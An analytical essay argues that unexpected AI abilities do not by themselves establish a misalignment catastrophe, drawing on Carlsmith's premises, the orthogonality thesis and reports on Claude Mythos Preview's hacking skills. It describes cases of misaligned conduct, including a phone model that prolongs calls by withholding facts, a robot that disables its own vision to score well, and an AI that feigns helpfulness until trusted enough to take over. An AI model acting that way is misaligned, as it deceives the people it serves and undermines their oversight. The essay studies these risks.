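# Why capability surprise alone does not yield the AI misalignment catastrophe argument

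## Abilities, goals and the three kinds of risk

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train most of a system's abilities into it rather than writing them by hand. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system does well on examples or tasks. The developers then test the system to find out what it can do, and sometimes it can do more than they thought. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that equals very skilled people at most mental work, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that if a company misses an ability in its own model, users will probably find it.

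People often cite such surprises to support a much larger fear, that advanced AI systems will act against humanity and take control from it. This outcome is usually called a misalignment catastrophe because, on the standard account, it happens when a system has goals its developers did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument for this risk in six premises. Surprising abilities support that argument less than they seem to, because a developer can misjudge a system's abilities and still be right about its goals.

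Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a company trains a model to write and repair software. After release, its engineers discover that the model can also break into computers by finding flaws in other people's programs and writing code to exploit them, which they had thought well beyond its abilities. But it does this only when a user asks.

In the second case, a company trains a model to answer customers' questions by telephone. Its skills turn out as the tests predicted. After some months, the managers notice that it keeps people on the line by holding back the one fact that would settle the matter and asking for details it already has. The company had hoped for short calls, but something in training favoured long ones, and the model now pursues them with skills that everyone knew it had.

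A system's capabilities are what it can do if someone directs it to, or if it directs itself. Its dispositions are what it tends to do or aim at when it has the choice, and its goals are the dispositions that the catastrophe argument concerns. The software company had a capability surprise because its system turned out to have an ability the developers thought unlikely. The telephone company had a goal surprise because its system turned out to pursue a goal the developers thought unlikely. Both kinds of surprise depend on someone's expectations, so the same model might surprise one team and not another.

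Saying that a machine has "goals" requires few assumptions about it. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, borrows an account from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a goal when attributing that goal helps people to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Such a system typically moves towards the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. A chess program has the goal of capturing the queen in this sense, and the telephone model has the goal of long calls.

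The two kinds of surprise also call for different evidence. A tester can learn whether a model is able to break into a computer by asking it to try, perhaps with some coaxing or a little retraining. If the model succeeds, the tester still has to watch what it does when nobody has asked to learn whether it would break in on its own.

### Misaligned behaviour

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. This excludes failures that come only from a lack of competence. Suppose designers build a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudged whether a share would rise. The designers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to make money, as they wanted, so Carlsmith counts its behaviour as unintended but not misaligned. Dung makes the same point with a crude chess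 program that tries to win but loses to mediocre players because it is bad at chess.

Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target rather than a nuclear plant melting down, and to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Misalignment can be treated as a separate danger because a capable system with the wrong goals, unlike nuclear contamination that is merely hard to clean up, might try to evade the people dealing with it, and might do so with more skill than they have.

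The distinction between problems with a system's abilities and problems with its goals is not perfectly sharp. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out to Carlsmith that, given the trading system's false beliefs, its owners would have preferred that it try to lose money. In that sense, it was trying to do something they did not want. Carlsmith responds by appealing to a common-sense reading of the goals and abilities that designers have in mind together, and he admits that he has no rigorous account of the difference. This is a real weakness for borderline cases, but neither the software model nor the telephone model is one.

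Most misaligned behaviour would also fall far short of a catastrophe. In another of Carlsmith's examples, designers want a system that runs an electrical grid to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only A in certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but humanity's future is in no danger. Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with a system's objectives lead it to try to gain or keep control over resources, people or its own operation in ways its designers did not intend.

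A rival definition of misalignment depends on whether the system could have done better, regardless of where its behaviour came from. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, gives this definition in an appendix, where Chen and colleagues wanted a notion of misalignment that they could measure. They call a model capable of a task if it has even a latent capacity for it. It is enough that careful prompting, or further training on far less data than the model first learned from, brings out an ability the model already has. A model then counts as misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can both produce A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

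Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 short programming problems. For 30 of these they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that runs one step too far or a single mistyped character. They then placed three worked examples before each new problem, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes with buggy ones. Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy examples. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between results after correct and buggy examples was wider for larger models. Since the same models did better after correct examples, they concluded that the models had the ability to write better code but were misaligned. They doubted that unusual input explained much of the gap, because the public code in the training data contains many similar bugs. They attributed the result to training, which had taught Codex to continue text in the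 same style rather than to help the person who typed it.

An experimenter can apply this definition without deciding what, if anything, a model wants, but it gives some odd results. A user who asks a chatbot for help with a bank robbery would prefer help to a refusal. The chatbot may well be able to help and to recognise what the user wants, so its refusal counts as misaligned with that user, even though the developers wanted it to refuse. Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the definition has problems, but do not go into detail.

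Under the Codex definition, a capability surprise can move a model from incompetent to misaligned, but only if the model has already failed to do what its users wanted. Suppose developers attribute a model's buggy code to lack of skill, and then a little extra training reveals that it could have written clean code all along. Its behaviour is the same as before, but it now counts as misaligned because it produced buggy code when it could tell that its users wanted clean code and was able to write it. The discovery changed the explanation of a failure that people had already seen. The software model in the first case breaks into computers when its users want it to and otherwise does its job, so it is not misaligned with them on this definition either.

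Carlsmith's definition is the more useful of the two for an argument about AI systems that turn against people, because that argument is about objectives.

### Misuse and accident

Misuse is harm caused by a person who directs a system to harmful ends. An accident, in the narrow sense, is harm done by a system that pursues the intended goal but errs, breaks or has unforeseen side effects. A thief who has the software model empty a bank's accounts is misusing it. It is an accident if a hospital technician asks the model to probe the hospital's network for weaknesses and the probe shuts down the monitors on a ward.

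Shah and colleagues class cases like the thief's as misuse, even though the developers never wanted to build a thief's assistant and the model's obedience is arguably a defect in its goals. They define misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, and their test is which party has the bad intent, which here is the thief. Developers can have bad intent too, and Dung notes that a system faithfully aligned with malicious designers might do enormous harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that catastrophic misuse of a very powerful system depends on the system being fairly well aligned, since an operator who cannot get it to pursue a plan cannot carry out the plan with it. If they are right, then the more reliably an unexpectedly powerful system follows orders, the more the danger comes from whoever gives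 them.

Distinguishing the three kinds of risk matters because they have different limits. Dung observes that accidents are usually limited in space and time. Misuse requires people to keep taking part, but a misaligned system more powerful than humanity might keep working against human interests without anyone's involvement.

Not everyone uses these words this way, and if "accident" is defined broadly, the claim about surprising abilities rules out very little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and expressly includes cases in which the designer specified the wrong objective. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish sooner because its objective mentions only cleaning, switches off its own vision so that it finds no messes because it is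 rewarded for a mess-free environment, or puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping. The paper calls all of these accidents. On Carlsmith's definition, the first two are misaligned behaviour, since the robot does well by a faulty objective, and only the third is an accident in the narrow sense, a blunder by a robot that is still learning. If "accident" also covers an AI that seizes power in pursuit of a badly chosen objective, then the claim that a surprising ability, with goals as intended, threatens only misuse or accident does not exclude the case it was supposed to exclude.

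The broad usage is common. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still applies "accidental" to any unintended harm, including harm from a system that carries out its assigned task effectively. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists possible loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Shah and colleagues draw the line closer to Carlsmith's. They separate misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from mistakes, where it does not know that harm will follow. Their example of a mistake is an AI running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

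Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue for a further category, structural risk, in which a technology works as designed and nobody obviously abuses it, but it still makes the world more dangerous by changing people's incentives. Their example is AI that helps a state track its rival's nuclear submarines. The rival, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. An unexpected ability could cause this kind of harm too, so misuse and accidents are not the only risks from surprising abilities. But structural harm involves no fault in a system's goals, so it does not fill the gap in the misalignment argument.

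Among published classifications, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) separates capabilities from goals especially well. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents by the kind of harm, with separate headings for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, AI that possesses dangerous capabilities, and AI that lacks capability or robustness. Under the second heading, it notes that dangerous capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures. We therefore cannot tell which of these routes to expect just from knowing that a system has a dangerous capability.

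Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is less helpful because, although it treats misalignment as a cause of risk in its own right, its chapter on dangerous capabilities includes power-seeking alongside deception and autonomous replication. A tendency to seek power is a disposition, not a capability, and readers who see it listed there can easily mistake evidence that a system is able to acquire power for evidence that it tends to seek it.

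### Intended and foreseen

Carlsmith's definition depends on the word "intended", which is hard to apply, as he discusses in a long footnote. People can intend a result without foreseeing its details. The designers of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, did not foresee its every move, but at a higher level of description they intended its strong play and left the moves to the program. A developer may also think it likely that a system will seek power in ways the developer does not want, and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts that behaviour as unintended, though not as unforeseen, and concedes that the choice "isn't particularly principled". In other cases, there may be no fact about whether the designers intended a behaviour, such as a robot's reaction to an asteroid strike, because they never thought about asteroids.

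Carlsmith thinks replacing "unintended" with "unwanted" would not help much, because too many ordinary shortcomings are unwanted. For example, people would like their trading system to make more money than it does, but that shortcoming is a lack of skill.

When Slattery and colleagues sort risks by cause, they treat "intended" and "expected" as the same idea. They call a risk intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. By this definition, AlphaGo's surprising moves are unintentional and the behaviour that the developer expected but did not want is intentional, which is the opposite of Carlsmith's answer in both cases.

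Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) makes a different objection to the vocabulary. "Accident" suggests an effect that nobody could predict and "misuse" suggests a villain, but Krueger expects most of the danger to come from people who deploy a risky technology negligently and should have known better. In the comments, Krueger asked one reader whether "intend" meant that developers sought an outcome or merely that they could have predicted it. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah seems right that an accident can be someone's fault, but Krueger's question about "intend" is a good one, and calling an outcome an accident does not settle it.

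A single event can fall into more than one category. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI to plan his company's strategy. He knows it will make his business thrive, and he buys it even though he suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. When they do take over, the systems' own values prevail, which looks like misalignment. Bob chose this outcome knowingly, which looks like misuse, and for the legislators who let him choose it, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that an outcome need not result from one party's values. The story bears on the question about surprise because the AI's goals were bad, and Bob knew it, before the AI had power over anything.

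This is why it helps to treat "foreseen" and "intended" as separate conditions. A goal can be foreseen but unintended, as when developers know of a flaw and accept it. An unexpected gain in power could then be disastrous even though the system's goals surprised nobody. The misalignment argument therefore needs a premise that the goals are wrong, but does not strictly need one that they are surprising.

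### Instrumental convergence

People who argue from ability to danger often cite the orthogonality thesis, which Dung takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. If the thesis is right, we cannot infer from a system's great ability that its goals are good or that they are bad.

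The other is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power helps with most goals, so agents with many different goals will tend to seek it. Bostrom, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, lists several things that are useful for almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. OpenAI saw a rudimentary version when it trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Although it rewarded them only for hiding and finding, they learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps because controlling these helped them win. Carlsmith's version of the thesis is conditional. If a capable, strategically aware system already plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, one should expect by default that under some circumstances it will seek power its designers did not intend it to have. He presents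 this as an empirical claim that could be false, since a grid system might scheme to favour town A without ever considering plans that involve gaining power. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme amounts of power do not generally serve a goal better than moderate amounts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that they do when the goal is open-ended, such as maximising pleasure with no limit of time or place. They call the argument from instrumental convergence to an AI takeover credible, but do not claim it is established. Power is also useful to systems with good goals, but Carlsmith observes that such goals can themselves determine which ways of getting it are acceptable. So even if the thesis is true, predicting harm from it also requires a premise about what a system's goals are.

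If a system has an ability its developers thought unlikely, but its goals are still the ones they foresaw and intended, the surprise is a reason to fear misuse or accident. The argument for a misalignment catastrophe needs a further premise about the system's goals.

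## Why an unexpected ability does not complete the misalignment argument

In numbered steps, the claim about surprising abilities is this:

1. A misalignment catastrophe happens only if an AI system has problematic goals, which lead it to act in ways its developers did not intend, and also has enough power to disempower humanity in pursuit of them.
2. A capability surprise bears directly only on the system's power.
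3. If the system's goals are the ones its developers foresaw and intended, they are not problematic.
4. Therefore, if a system turns out to be unexpectedly able but its goals are the ones its developers foresaw and intended, no misalignment catastrophe follows.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 3 without step 2, so it does not depend on the surprise. Someone who discovers an unexpected ability learns more about what the system can do, but gets no direct evidence about what it will try to do.

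Step 1 is true largely by definition. If a system disempowers humanity because its developers wanted it to, its behaviour was intended and the catastrophe is misuse. If it has bad goals but little power, the harm stays limited, as with the electrical grid that neglects town B. Published versions of the argument also separate the two conditions. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists high capability among the preconditions, separately from the claims that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones, that some of these systems will seek power, and that humanity will permanently lose control as a result.

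But "problematic" has to mean more than imperfect. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. Its goals are misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to see much less wrong with disempowering people than it should, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh the loss. Holden Karnofsky of the AI company Anthropic thinks the first AIs of roughly human level might be somewhat misaligned without all of them seeking power, and that people could get useful work from them with relatively simple precautions (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, 80,000 Hours podcast, 2025). So even proof that an AI had unexpectedly misaligned goals would not show that they were misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe.

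An example from Thorstad also helps with step 2. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Suppose he discovers that he could get away with it. The bank would then have good reason to improve its locks, but the discovery would not show that he is willing to rob it.

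He uses the example to separate three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that power may help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue power, which does not follow from the first because an agent usually has several goals and may refuse to sacrifice some of them for others. The third is that the agents who do pursue power will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on this third claim, which is much stronger than the other two and does not follow from them.

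Step 3 also looks true by definition, since misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour, but only if "foreseen and intended" covers how the system will pursue its goals as well as the goals themselves. Developers can intend an instruction without foreseeing how a system will carry it out. Broadening the condition makes the step more secure but makes it harder to know that a real system meets the condition.

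### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

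The main reason to accept the orthogonality thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. Bostrom also draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a system could learn everything about what is good and still not care about it. But the thesis does not depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them.

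The thesis would also hold if there were moral facts that every fully rational agent would obey, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is narrower than full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We might call the man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Carlsmith argues that if programmers build an AI to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it will not conclude that it ought to win.

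People often cite the orthogonality thesis against the comforting thought that a sufficiently intelligent system would be wise enough to be good. But the thesis also means that a system that turns out much cleverer than its developers expected may still have exactly the goals they gave it. Bostrom writes that if designers can give a system a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that greater intelligence will make it more resourceful in doing so. Developers cannot take reassurance from the thesis either, because, as Bostrom adds in a footnote, it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent system any particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

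Thorstad argues that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence of an ability, knowing what a decent agent would do, but weaker evidence of what a far more powerful system would do if it had the chance.

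How much we can infer from the orthogonality thesis depends on how we read it. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, points out that Bostrom's formulation covers only what is possible in principle. This weak reading leaves room for strong correlations in practice between how intelligent AI systems are and what they want. On the strong reading, no law links the two, so we would learn nothing about a system's goals from knowing how intelligent it is. Height and shoe size are independent only in the weak sense. A very tall person can have small feet, but knowing a stranger's height still helps us guess their shoe size.

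Bostrom's arguments support the weak reading. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values, but that engineering forecast needs its own evidence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis as unrealistic because, in living things, intelligence evolved to serve survival and came with values built in. This is a reason to doubt the strong reading, but it does not show that other combinations of intelligence and values are impossible.

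The numbered argument needs only the weak reading, because step 2 is about what a capability surprise shows directly. A surprising ability could be indirect evidence of a surprising goal if ability and goals are linked in practice, perhaps because the same training shapes both. But that link would then be the further premise, and anyone who relies on it would have to defend it.

The strong reading would not support the inference from ability to catastrophe either. If goals were wholly independent of intelligence, learning how intelligent a system is would not change how likely its goals are to be bad. Some people also argue that the range of possible goals is enormous and that very few of them are compatible with human survival. This makes bad goals likely only if something like chance selects a system's goals, but developers are trying to select them deliberately, whether or not they succeed.

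### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gives each premise of his argument a probability, on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. This lets readers see how ability and goals combine. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what would follow from gaining power over people.

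In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to judge the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) reported their figures beside his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table gives both sets of figures, uses Thorstad's short names for the premises, and roughly sorts the premises by subject.

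| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | Ability |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Developers and markets |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | Objectives |
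| Power-seeking: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Objectives, with ability and circumstances |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Ability, relative to human countermeasures |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% | The value of the result |

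Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5 per cent. He asks readers to treat them as tentative, and says his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The product is also a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent without changing the six figures. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future, but did not tie this to 2070 or to the six premises.

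Now suppose that developers discover abilities so far beyond their expectations that all doubts about power disappear. In the calculation, possibility and disempowerment both rise to 1:

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

The risk has almost quadrupled, from 5 to 20 per cent, without any new evidence about the systems' goals. If good evidence about those goals then halves alignment difficulty, from 0.40 to 0.20, the risk falls to about 10 per cent. If the evidence reduces alignment difficulty to 0, the risk is 0, whatever the systems can do.

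The same point holds for any value of alignment difficulty. If we call that value *p*, the total risk is about 0.13*p* before the surprise and 0.49*p* after it. The surprise makes the risk almost four times as large, but the risk would be zero if *p* were zero. Such an increase in a risk of this size is still serious.

The multiplier can be much larger for people with different doubts. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment difficulty but thought the damage was very unlikely to grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Their six probabilities multiply to about 0.2 per cent, although they gave 1 per cent as their overall forecast. Setting the probabilities for possibility and disempowerment to 1 raises the product to about 5 per cent, or 25 times as much. Someone who is calm about AI mainly because a takeover seems too difficult should therefore be far more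 troubled by a capability surprise than someone who is calm because the systems' goals seem sound.

These calculations are only illustrative. No discovery about ability could raise the probability of disempowerment to 1, because disempowerment also depends on how people respond, and Carlsmith thinks the world might respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage. Alignment difficulty concerns how hard it is to build safe systems, so careless developers might still build a dangerous one even if safe ones were easy to build. To represent a world in which every system has the goals its developers intended, we should also set the probability of power-seeking to 0, because that premise requires problems with the systems' objectives, though the product is 0 either way.

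The most important assumption is that the estimate for alignment difficulty stays at 40 per cent after news about ability. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt this. Whether a system in use will seek power depends on its capabilities, objectives and circumstances together. A system with a known flaw may have behaved well only because it was too weak to do anything else, or the new ability may be a sign that training has changed the system's goals. In either case the estimate should rise, and the true multiplier would be larger than four. But the discovery could also reduce the multiplier. Carlsmith expects frightening failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and a frightening discovery about ability might have some of the same effects before anything had failed.

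### Surprise and uncertainty

Step 3 of the numbered argument concerns the goals a system actually has, about which developers can only have better or worse evidence. The missing premise need not be a goal surprise, since developers may already know of a flaw or may never have formed any expectation about their system's goals. If the company with the telephone model had never considered how long calls would be, the long calls would not have surprised anyone, but its customers would have waited just as long.

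Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reconstructs the argument without relying on surprise. Its first premise is that agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power. Intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals, and it may be hard to give a system the right ones, or at least to know before deployment that one has succeeded. Developers therefore should not be extremely confident, before deploying a very capable system, that it will not seek power. Deploying such a system is a serious gamble if superhuman abilities combined with a desire for power would be catastrophically dangerous. Tarsney is unsure how much weight this argument deserves, partly because it is not yet clear that alignment is hard.

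The formal part of the paper shows that predictions about an agent's choices depend on what the developers know about its goals. Tarsney represents ignorance of those goals by assigning each possible outcome a random value, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose an agent must choose between a path leading only to outcome A and a path that will later let it choose between B and C. It will take the second path if it likes either B or C better than A. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a two in three chance of choosing the path with more options. Keeping options open is a simple form of power, and this is a small example of instrumental convergence. But the two in three chance reflects an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, and developers who know that the agent likes A best can predict that it will take the path to A.

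Hadshar reaches a similar position from a review of the evidence and interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. Hadshar concludes that, on the evidence so far, nobody should be very sure either that the danger from misaligned power-seeking is large or that there is none, and that the inability to rule it out is itself a reason for serious concern. The interviews included no sceptics, so they are a poor guide to opinion in general, but they show what some worried researchers base their worry on. Several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of it. One answered "Exactly" when Hadshar suggested that details of what current systems can do did not seem very important to the researcher's view.

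So the further premise can be weaker than a goal surprise, requiring only that developers lack good grounds for confidence that a system's goals are acceptable. This premise is easier to defend but supports less, because developers can lack those grounds even when the goals are fine, and lacking them does not make a catastrophe probable. Thorstad's question about degree also applies here, since developers may be unsure whether a system's goals are exactly right and still have good reason to think they are nowhere near catastrophic.

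Good behaviour so far may not be enough to give us confidence in an AI's goals. Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to act as helpfully and honestly as possible while people put it in charge of more and more, leaving no bad behaviour for anyone to find. This possibility is a reason to look for evidence about a system's goals beyond its observed behaviour, but it is not evidence that any particular well-behaved system is planning to take over.

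A capability surprise matters to this version of the argument because it raises the confidence developers need in a system's goals. Suppose their tests leave a one-in-a-thousand chance that the goals are badly wrong. If the worst the system can do is lose some invoices, they may reasonably accept that risk. If they then learn that it could shut down a country's power supply, the same chance may be far too high, even though the evidence about its goals has not changed.

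In interview remarks that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky applied this kind of reasoning to when he would pause development if he ran an AI company. He saw no good reason to pause, however capable the AI, if there was a strong enough case that it was not trying to take over the world and would do more good than harm. He would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. He called the cases in between the grey area, where an AI might be able to take over and might want to, and nobody knows. He thought the decision in those cases depends on what a pause would achieve, which is a political judgement. A capability surprise can put a system in that grey area without any change in its goals, if its developers had relied on its weakness and gathered little evidence about those goals.

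## Unexpected abilities in systems that pursue intended goals

A real case closely resembles the invented company whose software model turned out to be able to break into computers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in the model's coding, reasoning and ability to work on its own, and noted that the same improvements help it both repair flaws and exploit them. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of organisations, mainly because of how people might misuse it.

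### Claude Mythos Preview

A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in Firefox into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. That figure makes the skill look broader than it was, because almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models after the testers removed those two flaws.

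Outside researchers soon produced harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to gain full control of the engine, and no other model with the same setup gained full control through any. In a larger test of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, though the creators of the smaller one checked the results.

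The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, independently tested Mythos Preview. The hardest task any model completed in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second one that no earlier model had completed. But nobody was defending these networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

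An ability that developers did not train for may not surprise them, and Anthropic had early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very strong in general. The best evidence of surprise comes from forecasts of the pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

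The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about writing exploits. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose sharply after Anthropic gave out access, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, which funded a great deal of searching. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, the model found just one minor flaw. The surprise was therefore mainly that an expected ability arrived early, and it was clearest for exploits.

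None of these results depends on the model having a goal its developers did not intend. Carlini and colleagues say the model finds and exploits flaws "when directed by a user to do so", and AISI told it to attack and gave it network access. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. They were authorised to ask, but a criminal with the same access could have made the same request.

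### The restricted release

Anthropic says it withheld the model from general release mainly because of its hacking skills. These skills help both defenders and attackers, and Anthropic judged that broad access could speed up attacks. *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that such abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic therefore gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems first. It also monitored them for misuse of the model, such as attempts to write computer worms.

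This plan was mostly a way to gain time. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 18 months. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release, so the company does not appear to have cancelled a launch in alarm.

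Anthropic's later decisions followed the same reasoning. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would require strong safeguards to keep the hacking skills "from being misused", and that no developer it knew of had yet built them. On 9 June 2026 it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. A weaker model answers in its place when users ask about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic also released the same model, without some of these safeguards, as a new version of Mythos. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

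These measures mainly control who can make which requests. They make sense if the danger is a person with bad intentions, but they would protect much less against a model with dangerous aims of its own, which would not need a customer to ask. Anthropic assessed the danger from such aims separately and judged it very low, though higher than for its earlier models. Its reason for restricting the hacking skills would have been just as strong if it had found no misalignment risk.

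### Forecasts of biological risk

AI models' knowledge of viruses has also surprised experts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. They also estimated the risk if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. On that condition, the median rose to 1.5 per cent. A group of 22 superforecasters gave similar answers.

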